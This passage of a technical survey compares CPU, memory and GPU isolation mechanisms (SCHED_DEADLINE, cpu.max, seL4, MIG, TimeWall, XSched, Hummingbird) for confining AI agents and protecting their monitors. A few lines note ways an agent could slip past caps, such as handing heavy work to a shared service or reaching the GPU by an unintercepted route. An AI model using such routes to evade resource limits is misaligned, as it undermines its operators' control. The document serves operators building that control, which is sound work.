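A reservation fixes how much processor time a program gets in each period but lets the scheduler decide when. The constant bandwidth server is a well-known method of doing this, and Linux kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling* describes the version in Linux, called SCHED_DEADLINE. Take a task that reserves 10 milliseconds in every 100:

1. When the task wakes after a long sleep, the scheduler gives it a budget of 10 milliseconds and a deadline 100 milliseconds away.
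2. Of all the tasks that are ready and have budget left, the scheduler runs the one with the earliest deadline.
3. The task's budget falls as it runs. When the budget reaches zero, the scheduler stops the task until its deadline.
4. At the deadline, the scheduler adds another 10 milliseconds to the budget and moves the deadline 100 milliseconds later.

A task might also go to sleep with some of its budget unused. Suppose it wakes with 8 milliseconds of budget and only 10 milliseconds to its deadline. Using the whole budget by then would take 80% of the processor, although the task reserved only 10%, and other tasks could miss their deadlines. The scheduler therefore divides the remaining budget by the time to the deadline. If the result is larger than the reserved share, it gives the task a full budget and a new deadline 100 milliseconds away.

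The guarantee holds only if the reservations fit on the machine. Linux refuses a new reservation if the total would exceed a limit, which is 95% of processor time by default. On a single core, running the task with the earliest deadline first meets every deadline as long as the tasks need no more than 100% of the core. The priority rule in the previous section guarantees this only up to 69%.

When tasks can move between cores, adding up their shares of processor time is no longer enough to show that they will meet their deadlines. For example, a system might have four cores and five tasks. Four of the tasks need almost no time but have slightly earlier deadlines, so they run first, one on each core. The fifth needs a whole core for its entire period, so this short delay makes it miss its deadline, although the total demand is barely more than one core. The documented remedy is to tie each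 task to one core.

Reservations also control timing less tightly than windows do. With a window of 2 milliseconds at a fixed place in every 10, a program never waits more than 8 milliseconds to run again. With a reservation of the same size, the scheduler may run the program at the start of one period and the end of the next, leaving a gap of 16 milliseconds. The job that needed 5 milliseconds of processor time, and took at most 29 in fixed windows, can take 37 under a reservation.

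A task can use time that another has reserved but isn't using, if an administrator enables this option. In an example from the documentation, two tasks each reserve 4 milliseconds in every 8, and the first goes to sleep after using 2. For the next 2 milliseconds, the scheduler counts the second task's running time against its reservation at the full rate, because the first task could still wake up and be entitled to its time. After that it counts only half, so the second task runs for 6 milliseconds instead of 4.

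SCHED_DEADLINE suits agents badly because a task with a reservation cannot start new processes, and agents start them constantly. Linux also has no such reservations for groups of processes. *Hierarchical Constant Bandwidth Server* (Andriaccio, 2026) proposes adding them for real-time programs, but its sixth version was still a request for comments in June 2026. In a reply under the same title, Lelli (2026) reported testing it with tasks that had to run every millisecond. A group with 60% of the processor in each 10-millisecond period missed about 10% of its deadlines, because it could go 4 milliseconds without running. A group with 30% in each 2-millisecond period missed none. For short deadlines, the length of the period can matter more than the size of the share.

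### Other ways to share a processor

The usual Linux tool for limiting an agent is a simpler setting called cpu.max. The Linux kernel documentation's *CFS Bandwidth Control* describes how it works. An administrator gives a group of processes a quota of CPU time for each period, which is 100 milliseconds by default. Once the group has used up its quota, the kernel stops the whole group until the next period. Any processes the agent starts count towards the same quota. The quota covers all cores together, so a test suite running on four cores uses up a 50-millisecond quota in 12.5 milliseconds and then stops for the remaining 87.5.

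A group can exceed its cap in a single period. The kernel hands out quota to each core in small portions, and a core can carry up to 1 millisecond of an unused portion into later periods. On a 24-core machine, a group could in theory exceed its quota by 24 milliseconds in one period, which is nearly twice a quota of 12.5 milliseconds. Its average use over many periods still stays within the quota. As with other Linux limits, the cap comes with no guarantee.

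Administrators can also let a group save unused quota, up to one period's worth. The argument for allowing this is that programs rarely exceed their quotas at the same time. If two programs each stay within their quotas 95% of the time, and their overruns are independent, both will exceed them together only 0.25% of the time. The overruns may not be independent for agents that all start the same nightly job. The savings are also too small to matter much here, because the longest period Linux allows is one second. An agent capped at 12.5% can therefore save at most 125 milliseconds towards tests that need 5 seconds.

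Limits can be nested, so that one tool call has its own quota inside the agent's larger one. Sun (2026), in a proposed addition to the kernel's *cgroup-v2* guide, explains that each level tracks its quota separately. The tool call stops when either quota runs out.

Another approach comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers write mathematical proofs about its code. In *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018) criticise the fixed time slices of avionics for slow responses to interrupts and poor use of the processor. In their design, a program can run only if it holds a scheduling context, an object containing a processor-time budget and a period. Changing a budget requires a separate permission, which an agent's tools would not have.

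The cap in seL4 is stricter than in Linux. Under cpu.max, a group limited to 10 milliseconds per 100 can run for the last 10 milliseconds of one period and the first 10 of the next, 20 in a row. seL4's *MCS Extensions* explains that seL4 returns budget exactly one period after the program began to use it. If a program with the same limit uses 4 milliseconds at time 0 and 6 at time 50, it gets the 4 back at time 100 and the 6 at time 150. The program therefore can't run for more than 10 milliseconds in any 100-millisecond stretch.

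A budget in seL4 only caps a program's processor time, and budgets may total more than the processor can supply. Priorities guarantee that if all the programs at or above a given level fit on the processor, they meet their deadlines however many lower-priority programs there are. An operator could give a monitor high priority and the agents' tools low priority, so that the tools use only the time left over.

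Scheduling contexts can also count a shared service's work against the budget of the agent that requested it. Under cpu.max, when an agent asks a service to do work such as compiling a program, that work counts against the service's quota, so the agent can escape its cap by handing over its heavy jobs. In seL4, a program can lend its scheduling context to the service along with the request, and the service then runs on the caller's budget. If the budget runs out halfway, the service can abandon the request and turn to the next caller.

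QNX, an operating system for embedded devices, enforces partitions' budgets only when the processor is fully loaded, according to QNX's *Adaptive Partitioning*. Otherwise, it gives unused time to any partition that can use it. It measures use over a sliding interval. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, a partition with a 10% budget that runs for 10 milliseconds without a break may have to wait 90 milliseconds for its next turn, although QNX's maker expects much shorter waits in most real systems. These budgets protect other partitions from an agent but don't limit the agent's total compute, because an agent with a 10% budget can use the whole processor when nothing else needs it.

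Even avionics systems can reuse idle time. Rose's *Memory Partitioning and Slack Scheduling Boost Performance in Safety-Critical Applications* describes Deos, an avionics operating system made by Rose's employer. When a task with a budget of 600 microseconds finishes in 400, Deos puts the other 200 into a pool that selected tasks can draw on. One aircraft's moving map had enough guaranteed time to redraw ten times a second, and with time from the pool it almost always redrew at least 20 times a second. Less important programs can have no budget and run only on time from the pool. This gives up the strict rule that one partition must not affect another's performance, but only for tasks that can do without the extra time.

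| Mechanism | Cap | Guarantee | Idle time | Ease of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARINC 653 windows | Strict | Yes, at fixed times | Stays idle | Easiest: engineers can check the table by hand |
| SCHED_DEADLINE | Strict, unless the task may reuse idle time | Yes, within each period | Ordinary programs can use it; reserved tasks can if allowed | Simple sum on one core, hard when tasks move between cores |
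| Linux cpu.max | Holds on average, with small overshoots | None | Any group below its cap can use it | Good for an average limit, poor for deadlines |
| seL4 scheduling contexts | Strict over any stretch one period long | Only for high-priority programs that fit | Lower-priority programs can use it, up to their caps | Proofs about the kernel's code, plus an analysis of priorities |
| QNX adaptive partitioning | Only when the processor is full | Yes, averaged over an interval | Lent to any partition | Harder, since timing depends on what other partitions do |

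In July, seL4 (2026) announced that the version of its kernel with scheduling contexts now has a proof of functional correctness on 64-bit RISC-V processors, while the proof for 64-bit Arm is still under way. Such a proof shows that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, but not that a particular program will meet a deadline. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes a research project that aims to provide that guarantee.

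For most agent tools, a cap that lets others use the idle time looks like a better choice than fixed windows. Their running times are unknown, so they gain little from the precise timing of a fixed schedule. A program that monitors agents has more reason to get a small window or a SCHED_DEADLINE reservation of its own, because a late reaction could be harmful. Its work is probably short and regular, so this would take little processor time.

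### Slowing, freezing or killing an agent at its limit

A program that runs out of processor time is only delayed. seL4 can also notify a supervising program, which may give the delayed program extra time or suspend it. Running out of memory is worse, because pausing a program does not free its memory.

Linux has a soft and a hard memory limit. When a program exceeds the soft limit, the kernel slows it down and tries to reclaim memory from it. At the hard limit, the kernel kills a process if it cannot reclaim enough memory. Zheng and colleagues argue that killing processes works badly for agents because restarting the container is slow, the agent loses its conversation with the model, and a second attempt may take a completely different path, so it may not reach the solution the first was approaching.

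The second reason seems overstated. The conversation that Zheng and colleagues say cannot be saved or moved is text, which the agent program could write to disk after every round. Running programs and half-finished changes are harder to recover. There may also be work to clean up outside the machine. Sharma and Shah recommend that a system terminating an agent cancel its outstanding requests, revoke its access tokens and close its sessions. If it cannot cancel a request, they recommend that it record what someone must do to repair the effects.

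Killing one tool call is much less disruptive than killing the whole agent. AgentCgroup, a prototype by Zheng and colleagues, allows this by putting each shell command into its own group of processes inside the agent's group. If a test suite uses too much memory, AgentCgroup first slows it and then freezes it. If that isn't enough, the kernel can kill the test suite while the agent program keeps running and receives an error.

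It makes these decisions inside the kernel because a separate monitoring program needs tens of milliseconds to react. Bursts last a second or two, and Zheng and colleagues saw memory grow by as much as 3 GB per second. At that rate, a program can take another 150 MB during a 50-millisecond delay.

AgentCgroup also lets the agent and the operating system exchange information. Before a tool call, the agent can declare whether it expects high or low memory use, and the system sets the soft limit to match. If the command still fails, the agent receives a plain-language message that reports the peak memory use and suggests trying something smaller, such as running fewer tests. This is sensible because a language model, unlike an ordinary program, can act on such advice. However, an agent that always declares a high need gets a high soft limit, so the cap on its whole group is still needed to limit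 its memory use.

The evidence for the AgentCgroup prototype is thin so far. Zheng and colleagues replayed memory recordings from three agent runs at 50 times their original speed, with one run marked as high priority. The runs' peak memory needs totaled 1,233 MB. With 1,100 MB available, ordinary Linux killed one of the low-priority runs, while AgentCgroup slowed both low-priority runs and let all three finish. The high-priority run took 2.8% longer.

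In a second test with 1,300 MB, the high-priority run's 95th-percentile wait for memory fell 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds. This doesn't mean that tool calls or whole tasks finish 29% sooner, because the figure covers only the wait for memory. The gain came from slowing down the low-priority runs. The messages to agents played no part, because the test replayed recorded runs, which cannot respond to advice. Whether real agents would use the advice well is an open question.

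Freezing keeps all of an agent's work, but the frozen programs also keep their memory, so freezing helps only if another program is about to finish and release memory. If every agent on a machine is frozen waiting for memory that the others hold, none can continue until an operator or the kernel kills one.

A system can also save the frozen agent to disk, which does free its memory. Park and colleagues estimated the cost of this from recordings of real tool calls and Amazon's prices for small virtual machines. Suspending the machine after every tool call cut the cost of running it by 65%, but the charges for saving and restoring it so often raised the total bill to 4.9 times that of leaving it on. At current prices, it makes sense to suspend agents only for long waits, such as waiting overnight for a person to approve the next step.

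### Counting instructions instead of time

All of these methods measure processor time. WebAssembly allows a limit on instructions instead. It is a format for compiled programs that run inside a runtime, a protective layer of software that checks every memory access. One runtime, Wasmtime, can give a program a budget of instructions, called "fuel". The program uses up fuel as it executes and has to yield when the fuel runs out.

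Zaeske and colleagues suggest that fuel could replace time windows in ARINC 653 systems. A partition would then run for a set number of instructions rather than milliseconds, which would allow much finer scheduling. They also cite early research suggesting that fuel could help with interference between cores. They have not built or tested fuel-based scheduling. Their demonstration runs ARINC 653 applications in WebAssembly on a Linux-based system, with ordinary time windows.

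Fuel has the opposite weakness to windows on multicore chips. When other cores slow a program down, it still does the same amount of work but takes longer. Suppose a partition has fuel for a million instructions, which normally take a nanosecond each on average, so its turn lasts 1 millisecond. If heavy memory traffic from other cores triples that average, the turn lasts 3 milliseconds and the next partition starts 2 milliseconds late. A safe design would probably use fuel to limit the work and keep the timer as a backstop. It would also need a separate limit on operating-system calls, because fuel counts only the program's own instructions.

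With a fuel limit, a program given the same input stops at the same instruction whether or not the machine is busy, which makes it easier to work out why an agent's tool call hit its limit. But the tools have to be in WebAssembly, and most of the test suites and package installers that dominate coding work are not. Standard WebAssembly also runs only one thread at a time. Some agent systems already use WebAssembly for smaller tools. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), an agent system called IronClaw runs tools in a WebAssembly runtime when it calls them directly, mainly to restrict which files they can reach. Tools that it calls through a separate tool server don't get this protection.

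No published system appears to run an AI agent in an ARINC 653 or similar avionics partition. Zheng and colleagues measured agents under ordinary Linux scheduling, and Zaeske and colleagues ran conventional avionics-style programs. It is therefore unknown how an agent would behave when its tools run eight times slower, or whether it would give up on tests that seemed stuck.

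## Dividing a GPU between agents

A fixed schedule works on an ordinary processor because a timer can stop any program between two instructions. A GPU is much harder to stop. When an agent trains a small neural network, or runs one on its own machine, its program on the processor mostly sends commands to the GPU and collects the results. Some commands copy data, and most of the others start kernels, which are programs that run on the GPU and are unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

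*XSched* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains why these commands can run outside the schedule. One run of a neural network can need hundreds or thousands of kernels. The program queues them without waiting for each to finish, because waiting would leave the GPU idle between kernels. The GPU works through the queue in order, and the processor normally has no practical way to take back a queued command. The operating system can stop the agent's program when its window closes, but the GPU keeps running the commands the program has already sent.

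The overrun can last several milliseconds. *Hummingbird* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernels of a language model with 8 billion parameters took between 5 microseconds and 7.49 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. If a program starts the longest kernel 1 millisecond before its window closes, the GPU stays busy for the first 6.49 milliseconds of the next partition's window. That is about two-thirds of a 10-millisecond window, and the loss would be greater if the program had queued several such kernels.

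Newer NVIDIA GPUs can interrupt a running kernel to switch between processes. But they switch in simple rotation, and NVIDIA documents no way for other software to trigger the interruption at a chosen moment. Switching also takes longer than on a CPU, because a GPU keeps tens of megabytes of working data in its registers and caches.

### Keeping GPU work inside its window

*TimeWall* (Amert, Tong and colleagues, 2021) extends the ARINC 653 schedule to cover GPUs. It describes each partition by a triple (Θ, Π, Υ). As in the earlier formula for the longest time to finish, Θ is the length of the window and Π is the length of the cycle. Υ is the set of processor cores and accelerators reserved for the partition during the window. For example, (2, 3, {CPU 0, CPU 1, CPU 2, GPU 0}) gives a partition three cores and a GPU for 2 out of every 3 time units. Within a window, the scheduler gives priority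 to tasks with the earliest deadlines, and a lock lets only one task use the GPU at a time.

TimeWall prevents GPU work from starting too late to finish in its window, because it doesn't interrupt that work once it starts. Before each GPU access, which is a single kernel or copy, the system compares the time left in the window with the longest time the access can take. If there isn't enough time, the access is in its "forbidden zone" and the task must wait for the partition's next window. For example, a 3-millisecond kernel in a 20-millisecond window can start only in the first 17 milliseconds. Ordinary processor work can continue through the forbidden zone because the timer can still stop it. Another task may use the GPU during that time if its whole turn with the lock will fit.

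Forbidden zones make the worst case longer. Suppose a job has three kernels of 8 milliseconds each, and its partition has 20 milliseconds in every 40. If the GPU could pause and resume kernels instantly, the earlier formula would give 24 + 2 × 20 = 64 milliseconds. With forbidden zones, the job's worst arrival time is when slightly less than 8 milliseconds of the window remain. It then waits up to 28 milliseconds for the next window and runs two kernels in 16 milliseconds. The third kernel does not fit in the last 4 milliseconds, so it waits through those and the 20-millisecond gap. The total is 28 + 16 + 4 + 20 + 8 = 76 milliseconds. Shorter kernels would waste less time.

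### Budgets for each GPU access

To set the forbidden zones, Amert and colleagues needed to know how long each access could take. They timed the seven types of GPU operation in a program that detects pedestrians in video, over 25,000 frames. Measured on the GPU, no operation took more than 77 microseconds. But measured from the processor, one copy of an image to the GPU took 5,247 microseconds, 68 times as long.

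Such delays were rare, and 99.95% of these copies took no more than 200 microseconds. Amert and colleagues ruled out interrupts and power-saving features, and traced the delays to the NVIDIA library that programs use to communicate with the GPU. Sometimes the call that launches a kernel took several milliseconds instead of tens of microseconds. At other times the GPU finished promptly, but the call waiting for the result returned milliseconds later. The library's code is closed, so the researchers could not find the cause or rule out other delays of the same kind.

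A forbidden zone of 5,247 microseconds would take up 26% of a 20-millisecond window. To avoid this waste, Amert and colleagues set two separate limits for each operation. The forbidden zone uses the longest time measured on the GPU, which is 77 microseconds for the image copy. The budget uses the 99.95th percentile measured from the processor, plus a 10% margin in the main experiments, which gives 220 microseconds. Each access then goes through these steps:

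1. The program asks to start an operation. If the time left in the window is less than the budget, the system suspends the program until its next window.
2. Otherwise, the system sets a watchdog timer to go off at the start of the forbidden zone.
3. The program launches the operation and cancels the timer. If the launch is delayed and the timer goes off first, the system suspends the program before it can send the operation to the GPU.
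4. When the operation finishes, the system checks its budget. If the operation has gone over, the program receives a signal and abandons the current job, which in this case is one video frame.

For example, the image copy may start with 500 microseconds left in the window but has to wait if only 200 are left. If it starts, the timer goes off 423 microseconds later unless the program cancels the timer. The system can't simply kill an operation that exceeds its budget, because that would also break the GPU session of every other task in the same process.

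### How well TimeWall isolates partitions

Amert and colleagues first tested TimeWall with two small programs on an NVIDIA Titan V, each with 16-millisecond windows. The first program used the GPU at the start of its windows, where any overrun from the second would delay it. The second deliberately launched work near the end of its windows. With the forbidden zone in force, the first program took 98 to 99 microseconds longer than when it had the GPU to itself, however much work it had.

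The extra time is spent switching the GPU from one partition to another. Amert and colleagues calculated that saving the Titan V's working data takes about 52 microseconds and loading another partition's data takes as long again, for a total of about 103 microseconds. That is less than 1% of a 16-millisecond window but about 10% of a 1-millisecond window. In further tests with 4-millisecond tasks, windows of 8 and 16 milliseconds gave the fastest responses. Half-millisecond windows lost so much time to switching and forbidden zones that the backlog kept growing.

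The main experiment ran three copies of the pedestrian detector in 20-millisecond windows, with each copy processing 25 frames a second. The second partition had the other half of each 40-millisecond cycle and was either empty or ran a hostile workload that flushed the processor's caches, forced GPU switches and stressed the watchdog timer.

| Over 75,000 frames | Detector alone | Beside the hostile workload |
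|---|---|---|
| Dropped frames | 1,212 (1.6%) | 1,238 (1.7%) |
| Average response time | 14.81 ms | 14.61 ms |
| Longest response time | 19.40 ms | 16.54 ms |

The hostile workload had almost no effect. The longest response was 19.40 milliseconds without it, which still fitted within one window, and shorter with it. Amert and colleagues suggest this was because the detector dropped slightly more frames, which left more time for the rest. With the GPU lock but no forbidden zones or budgets, the longest response was 42.9 milliseconds. Without even the lock, the three copies interfered with each other so much that the average rose to 42.3 milliseconds, compared with 3.9 for a single copy.

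### Why small overrun rates add up

TimeWall kept to its schedule partly by dropping frames. Each frame needs 78 GPU operations: one copy of the image to the GPU, 64 kernels and 13 copies of results back. The detector drops a frame if any of them exceeds its budget. Let ρ be the probability that one operation stays within budget. If the operations are independent, all 78 stay within budget with probability ρ multiplied by itself 78 times, so

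drop rate = 1 − ρ⁷⁸

If the budget covers 99.9% of cases, ρ is 0.999 and ρ⁷⁸ is about 0.925, so the detector drops 7.5% of frames. Covering 99.95% of cases lowers the drop rate to 3.8%, and covering only 99% raises it to 54.3%.

The formula is a rough guide. When Amert and colleagues set budgets at exactly the 99.9th percentile of their measurements, the detector dropped almost three times as many frames as expected. Setting budgets 10% above the 99.95th percentile cut the drop rate to 1.6%.

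Occasional drops do little harm in video, where another frame follows 40 milliseconds later, but they would be a serious problem for an agent's longer jobs. By the same formula, a job of 1,000 operations would fail 39% of the time if each operation had a 99.95% chance of staying within budget, and training a network takes far more operations. An agent's system would probably have to record the overrun and let the job continue in its next window. This would keep the partitions separate but would no longer hold the job to its deadline.

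TimeWall also has limits that matter more for agents than for a pedestrian detector. Its worst-case times are measured, so a longer run could reveal a slower operation. A kernel an agent has just written has no measured time. No single access may be longer than the window, so TimeWall cannot run a 30-millisecond kernel in a 20-millisecond window unless someone splits the kernel. Amert and colleagues also rely on other methods to limit interference through the processor's caches and memory.

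TimeWall's most serious limitation for agents is that enforcement depends on the program's cooperation. The application makes the calls that set and cancel the timer, and it has to respond to the signal when it goes over budget. Amert and colleagues acknowledge that nothing enforces this convention. Avionics suppliers can check that their code follows it, but an agent that writes its own GPU code might leave out the calls by mistake, so TimeWall doesn't place a hard limit on such an agent.

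### Giving each agent part of the GPU

An operator can also divide a GPU in space, so that several agents use different parts of it at once. A GPU contains many streaming multiprocessors, the units that carry out its calculations. If the operator gives each agent its own multiprocessors, a kernel that never ends can occupy only its own agent's share, and the other agents don't have to wait for a turn.

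NVIDIA offers three ways to share a GPU. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run together with less switching, but it does not strictly isolate them. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides certain GPUs in hardware, giving each part its own multiprocessors and memory. It can divide an A100 into at most seven parts. Green Contexts, a newer software feature, reserve multiprocessors for a program but leave memory and data connections shared.

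Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested all three with six image-recognition networks. They first found the highest rate at which each network could process images without missing a deadline. One process then ran a network at this rate while a second ran the same network at a gradually increasing rate. If the isolation worked, the first process would keep meeting its deadlines.

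On an A100, the first process missed the most deadlines when the two processes simply shared the GPU, and far fewer under MPS. MIG, which gave each process three of the GPU's seven parts, kept misses close to zero for medium-sized networks. Large networks still missed some deadlines at high rates under MIG, so Martín and colleagues concluded that its isolation is incomplete. Small networks left so much of the GPU unused that all three arrangements worked well.

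Smaller partitions could also lower the rate a network sustained. One medium-sized network processed 95 images a second on the whole A100 and 76 on its MIG partition. The two largest networks kept their full rates of 52 and 55 images a second.

Green Contexts gave poor isolation on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Each process had four of the GPU's eight multiprocessors, but one process missed many deadlines when the other was busy. Martín and colleagues found that running both processes brought the device close to its 20-watt power limit, and the GPU's clock speed then fell to about half its maximum. Reserving multiprocessors for a process does not help much if another process can slow them down.

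The same test on the larger Jetson Orin AGX, which allows up to 50 watts, supports this explanation. Martín and colleagues again gave each process four multiprocessors and fixed the clock at 1.02 gigahertz, the smaller device's maximum. The isolation was then nearly as good as MIG's on the A100, and remained so with four processes, which used all 16 multiprocessors.

| Mechanism | What each agent gets to itself | What agents still share | Isolation measured by Martín and colleagues |
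|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | No strictly isolated part | Multiprocessors, memory and data connections | Usually better than plain sharing, but no guarantee |
| MIG | Multiprocessors and memory | Connection to the rest of the machine | Best overall, with some misses for large networks |
| Green Contexts | Multiprocessors | Memory, data connections and power | Poor on the Orin Nano, close to MIG on the Orin AGX |

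### The connection that MIG does not divide

MIG partitions each have their own memory, but they share the PCIe connection that carries data between the GPU and the rest of the machine. An agent loading a large dataset can therefore delay another agent, even though neither can access the other's partition.

Darzi, Bharadwaj and Balija (2025), in *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters*, model the connection as a fixed capacity divided among the programs using it at any moment. If a program has s bytes to move, receives bandwidth b and then needs c seconds of computation, its response takes roughly

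c + s/b

plus some random variation. Suppose the connection carries 20 gigabytes a second and a program needs to move 40 megabytes. The transfer takes 2 milliseconds when the program is alone and 6 milliseconds when it shares the connection equally with two others. Its computation takes the same time in both cases, so a bound on GPU time alone would miss the extra 4 milliseconds.

To measure the effect, Darzi and colleagues ran a service with a 15-millisecond response-time target beside a program that constantly moved large files through the GPU and another that trained a neural network. With fixed MIG partitions, the service missed its target on 16.4% of requests, and its 99th-percentile response time was 20.0 milliseconds. Only part of this delay came from PCIe, since the training program was included to compete for computing capacity.

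Darzi and colleagues then added a controller that could resize MIG partitions, move programs away from busy connections and slow down their disk traffic. The miss rate fell to 11.1% and the 99th percentile to 16.5 milliseconds, while throughput dropped by 3%. The 99th percentile is still above the target, and Darzi and colleagues don't claim that the controller guarantees it. Resizing partitions alone helped most, lowering the 99th percentile to 17.2 milliseconds, while moving programs alone lowered it to 17.8.

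The controller reacts too slowly for many agents. It takes a reading every 1 to 5 seconds and acts only after three bad ones in a row. Changing the MIG partitions then takes about 18 seconds. Coding agents' bursts on CPUs last a second or two, and similar bursts on a GPU would end before the controller responded. A permanent cap on each agent's transfers would take effect immediately, but it would slow agents down even when the connection was otherwise free.

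### Interrupting work already on the GPU

Fixed partitions leave much of a GPU idle when agents spend most of their time waiting for a model or a person. Operators of company clusters often dedicate whole GPUs to one task, and Hu and colleagues cite studies that found average GPU use of about 52% in Microsoft's clusters and below 25% in Alibaba's. Several recent systems run low-priority work in the idle time and clear it off the GPU when urgent work arrives. Their usefulness depends on how quickly they can clear it.

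XSched, a system by Shen and colleagues, has three levels of control, depending on what the hardware allows. At the first level, it sends only a few commands to the GPU at a time. When urgent work arrives, it stops sending other commands and waits for those few to finish. Sending one command at a time would shorten the wait, but on the devices tested it made programs take between 8% and 151% longer.

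At the second level, XSched can also cancel commands queued on the GPU that have not started. On NVIDIA GPUs, it does this by inserting a short check at the start of every kernel. If the processor has set a flag, the kernel exits immediately, and XSched launches it again later. At the third level, XSched interrupts the kernel that is already running.

Shen and colleagues measured the delays with 0.5-millisecond kernels and up to eight commands on the GPU at once. The 99th-percentile delay was about eight kernels, or 4 milliseconds, at the first level and about one kernel at the second. At the third level, it was 32 microseconds on an NVIDIA GV100, however long the kernels were. This speed depends on an undocumented driver interface that NVIDIA could change. One version of the third level restarts interrupted kernels from the beginning, so it works only for kernels that can safely run twice.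 *GPREEMPT*, by Fan, Ren and colleagues, reports interrupting GPU work within 40 microseconds without this restriction.

A 99th-percentile switch time does not bound the worst case, because up to one switch in a hundred can take longer, by an unknown amount. A schedule that switches partitions every 20 milliseconds makes 50 switches a second, so one could exceed the 99th percentile every two seconds on average.

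Hu and colleagues come closer to a bound with Hummingbird, which breaks low-priority kernels into smaller ones. A kernel consists of many blocks that the GPU can usually run separately. Across the AI programs that Hu and colleagues examined, 99.999% of blocks finished within 400 microseconds, even when the whole kernel took much longer. Hummingbird starts with enough blocks to fill the GPU once:

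blocks per piece = multiprocessors × occupancy × (most threads per multiprocessor ÷ threads per block)

A thread is one of a kernel's many parallel strands of work, and occupancy is the fraction of the maximum number of threads that the kernel can run at once. If a GPU has 100 multiprocessors that can each hold 2,048 threads, and a kernel has 256 threads per block and an occupancy of one half, the starting size of a piece is 100 × 0.5 × (2,048 / 256) = 400 blocks. A kernel of 4,096 blocks would be split into 11 pieces. Hummingbird then tries smaller pieces in case memory traffic is the bottleneck, and keeps reducing the size until the pieces stop getting faster.

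Urgent work waited 121 to 165 microseconds on average, depending on the workload, and splitting held the longest wait to 400 microseconds. Urgent requests met their time targets almost as often as they did with the GPU to themselves. The 400-microsecond limit depends on measured block times and does not always hold. Programmers can write blocks that take longer than that. Hummingbird cannot split kernels from closed-source libraries, so Hu and colleagues replaced most of these with open-source versions. It also does not split kernels whose blocks must wait for each other, or "persistent" kernels, which stay on the GPU and keep checking for work. During long idle periods, it rejoins split kernels to save time, which can delay an urgent request that arrives unexpectedly.

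Splitting kernels would work well with TimeWall. A 7.49-millisecond kernel needs a forbidden zone that takes up 37% of a 20-millisecond window. Splitting it into pieces of at most 0.4 milliseconds would reduce the forbidden zone to 2% of the window, though launching more pieces would add some overhead.

*gpu_ext* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts the controls in the GPU's driver, the part of the operating system that manages the device. An administrator can set how long each process's turn on the GPU lasts and can refuse a process's request for a new queue. In one test, two urgent programs received turns of up to 1 second, while four background programs received turns of 200 microseconds. The 99th-percentile delay in starting urgent work fell by 95%, and the background programs completed as much work as before.

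When programs needed more memory than the GPU had, changing the length of their turns made less than 1% difference. The programs spent most of their time moving data over PCIe, and a longer turn did not make the data arrive sooner. Policies for choosing which data to keep on the GPU improved the time to complete both programs by 55% to 92%. Weaver and Bakita (2025), in *Work-in-Progress*, also changed the GPU's own scheduling without modifying applications, and reduced the longest measured delay for high-priority work by 32% to 41%.

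| System | How it keeps GPU time free | Measured result | Bound or better tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeWall | Does not start work that may overrun the window | No visible overruns in tests | Bound, if measured times hold and programs cooperate |
| XSched | Holds back, cancels or interrupts commands | 99th-percentile delay from 4 ms down to 32 µs | Better tail |
| Hummingbird | Splits kernels into short pieces | 121–165 µs on average, 400 µs at most | Bound only for kernels it can split, based on measured times |
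| gpu_ext | Sets turn lengths in the driver | 95% lower 99th-percentile delay | Better tail |

Where a system enforces its limits also matters when agents write their own GPU code. XSched loads its libraries into the application's own process and intercepts commands before they reach the GPU. Hummingbird intercepts them in a similar way. An agent's program would presumably escape both if it reached the GPU by another route. The driver is a safer place to limit GPU time. Programs can send commands to the GPU without going through the driver each time, but the driver creates the queues they use and sets the length of each process's turns, and the GPU itself switches processes when a turn ends.

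If a kernel never finishes, TimeWall has no valid worst-case time for it, Hummingbird may be unable to split it, and the first two levels of XSched would wait for it forever. Only a mechanism that interrupts running kernels, such as XSched's third level or the GPU's own rotation between processes, can take the GPU away from it. Operators who let agents run arbitrary GPU code should therefore give each agent either a MIG partition or a separate process with turn lengths set in the driver. A program that monitors the agents should probably have its own MIG partition or GPU, plus caps on how much data its neighbours can send over PCIe.

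## Sharing a language-model server

Agents that call the same language model share a single program, the model server, which mixes their requests in the same kernels. MIG partitions and driver settings can keep two programs apart on a GPU, but they can't separate agents within one program. Any limit on one agent's share has to be enforced inside the server.

### How a server answers a request

*Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of inference. During prefill, the server reads the prompt, and it can process hundreds of tokens at once because it has them all from the start. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Each step in either phase is one pass through the whole model.

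To avoid repeating work, the server keeps intermediate results for every token it has already processed. This store, the key-value cache or KV cache, grows with each new token until the request ends. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gives its approximate size per token:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

Qwen3-14B, an open model, has 40 layers, with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 in each layer. The heads are the parts of a layer that relate a token to earlier ones. At two bytes per number, each token takes 163,840 bytes of key-value cache, so a conversation of 32,768 tokens takes about 5.4 GB.

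To generate a token, the GPU must read the model's weights from memory. One read can serve many requests, so the server batches them. It chooses a new batch before each step, and one step might process part of one agent's prompt while generating a token for each of a hundred other agents.

Verma ran the smaller Qwen3-8B on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The server generated 139.6 tokens a second when it handled one request at a time, and 10,230, or 73 times as many, when it handled requests in batches of 128. Latency rose from 1.83 to 2.82 seconds.

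A model server is efficient because it serves several agents at once, which conflicts with giving each agent an exclusive window. Programs on a processor core have to take turns anyway, so giving each its own window loses only the time left idle and the time spent switching.

### The longest time one call can take

An operator can build a worst-case time for a model call from a few limits. Suppose the prompt has P tokens and the server cuts the answer off at D tokens. The server reads at least g tokens of the prompt in each step, and no step takes longer than t. The last step of reading also produces the first token of the answer, so

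longest time to finish = Q + (⌈P/g⌉ + D − 1) × t

where Q is the longest wait before the server starts on the call.

Dai and colleagues found that the time for a step depends mainly on how many tokens it contains. For b tokens it is roughly

c + a × ⌈b/b₀⌉

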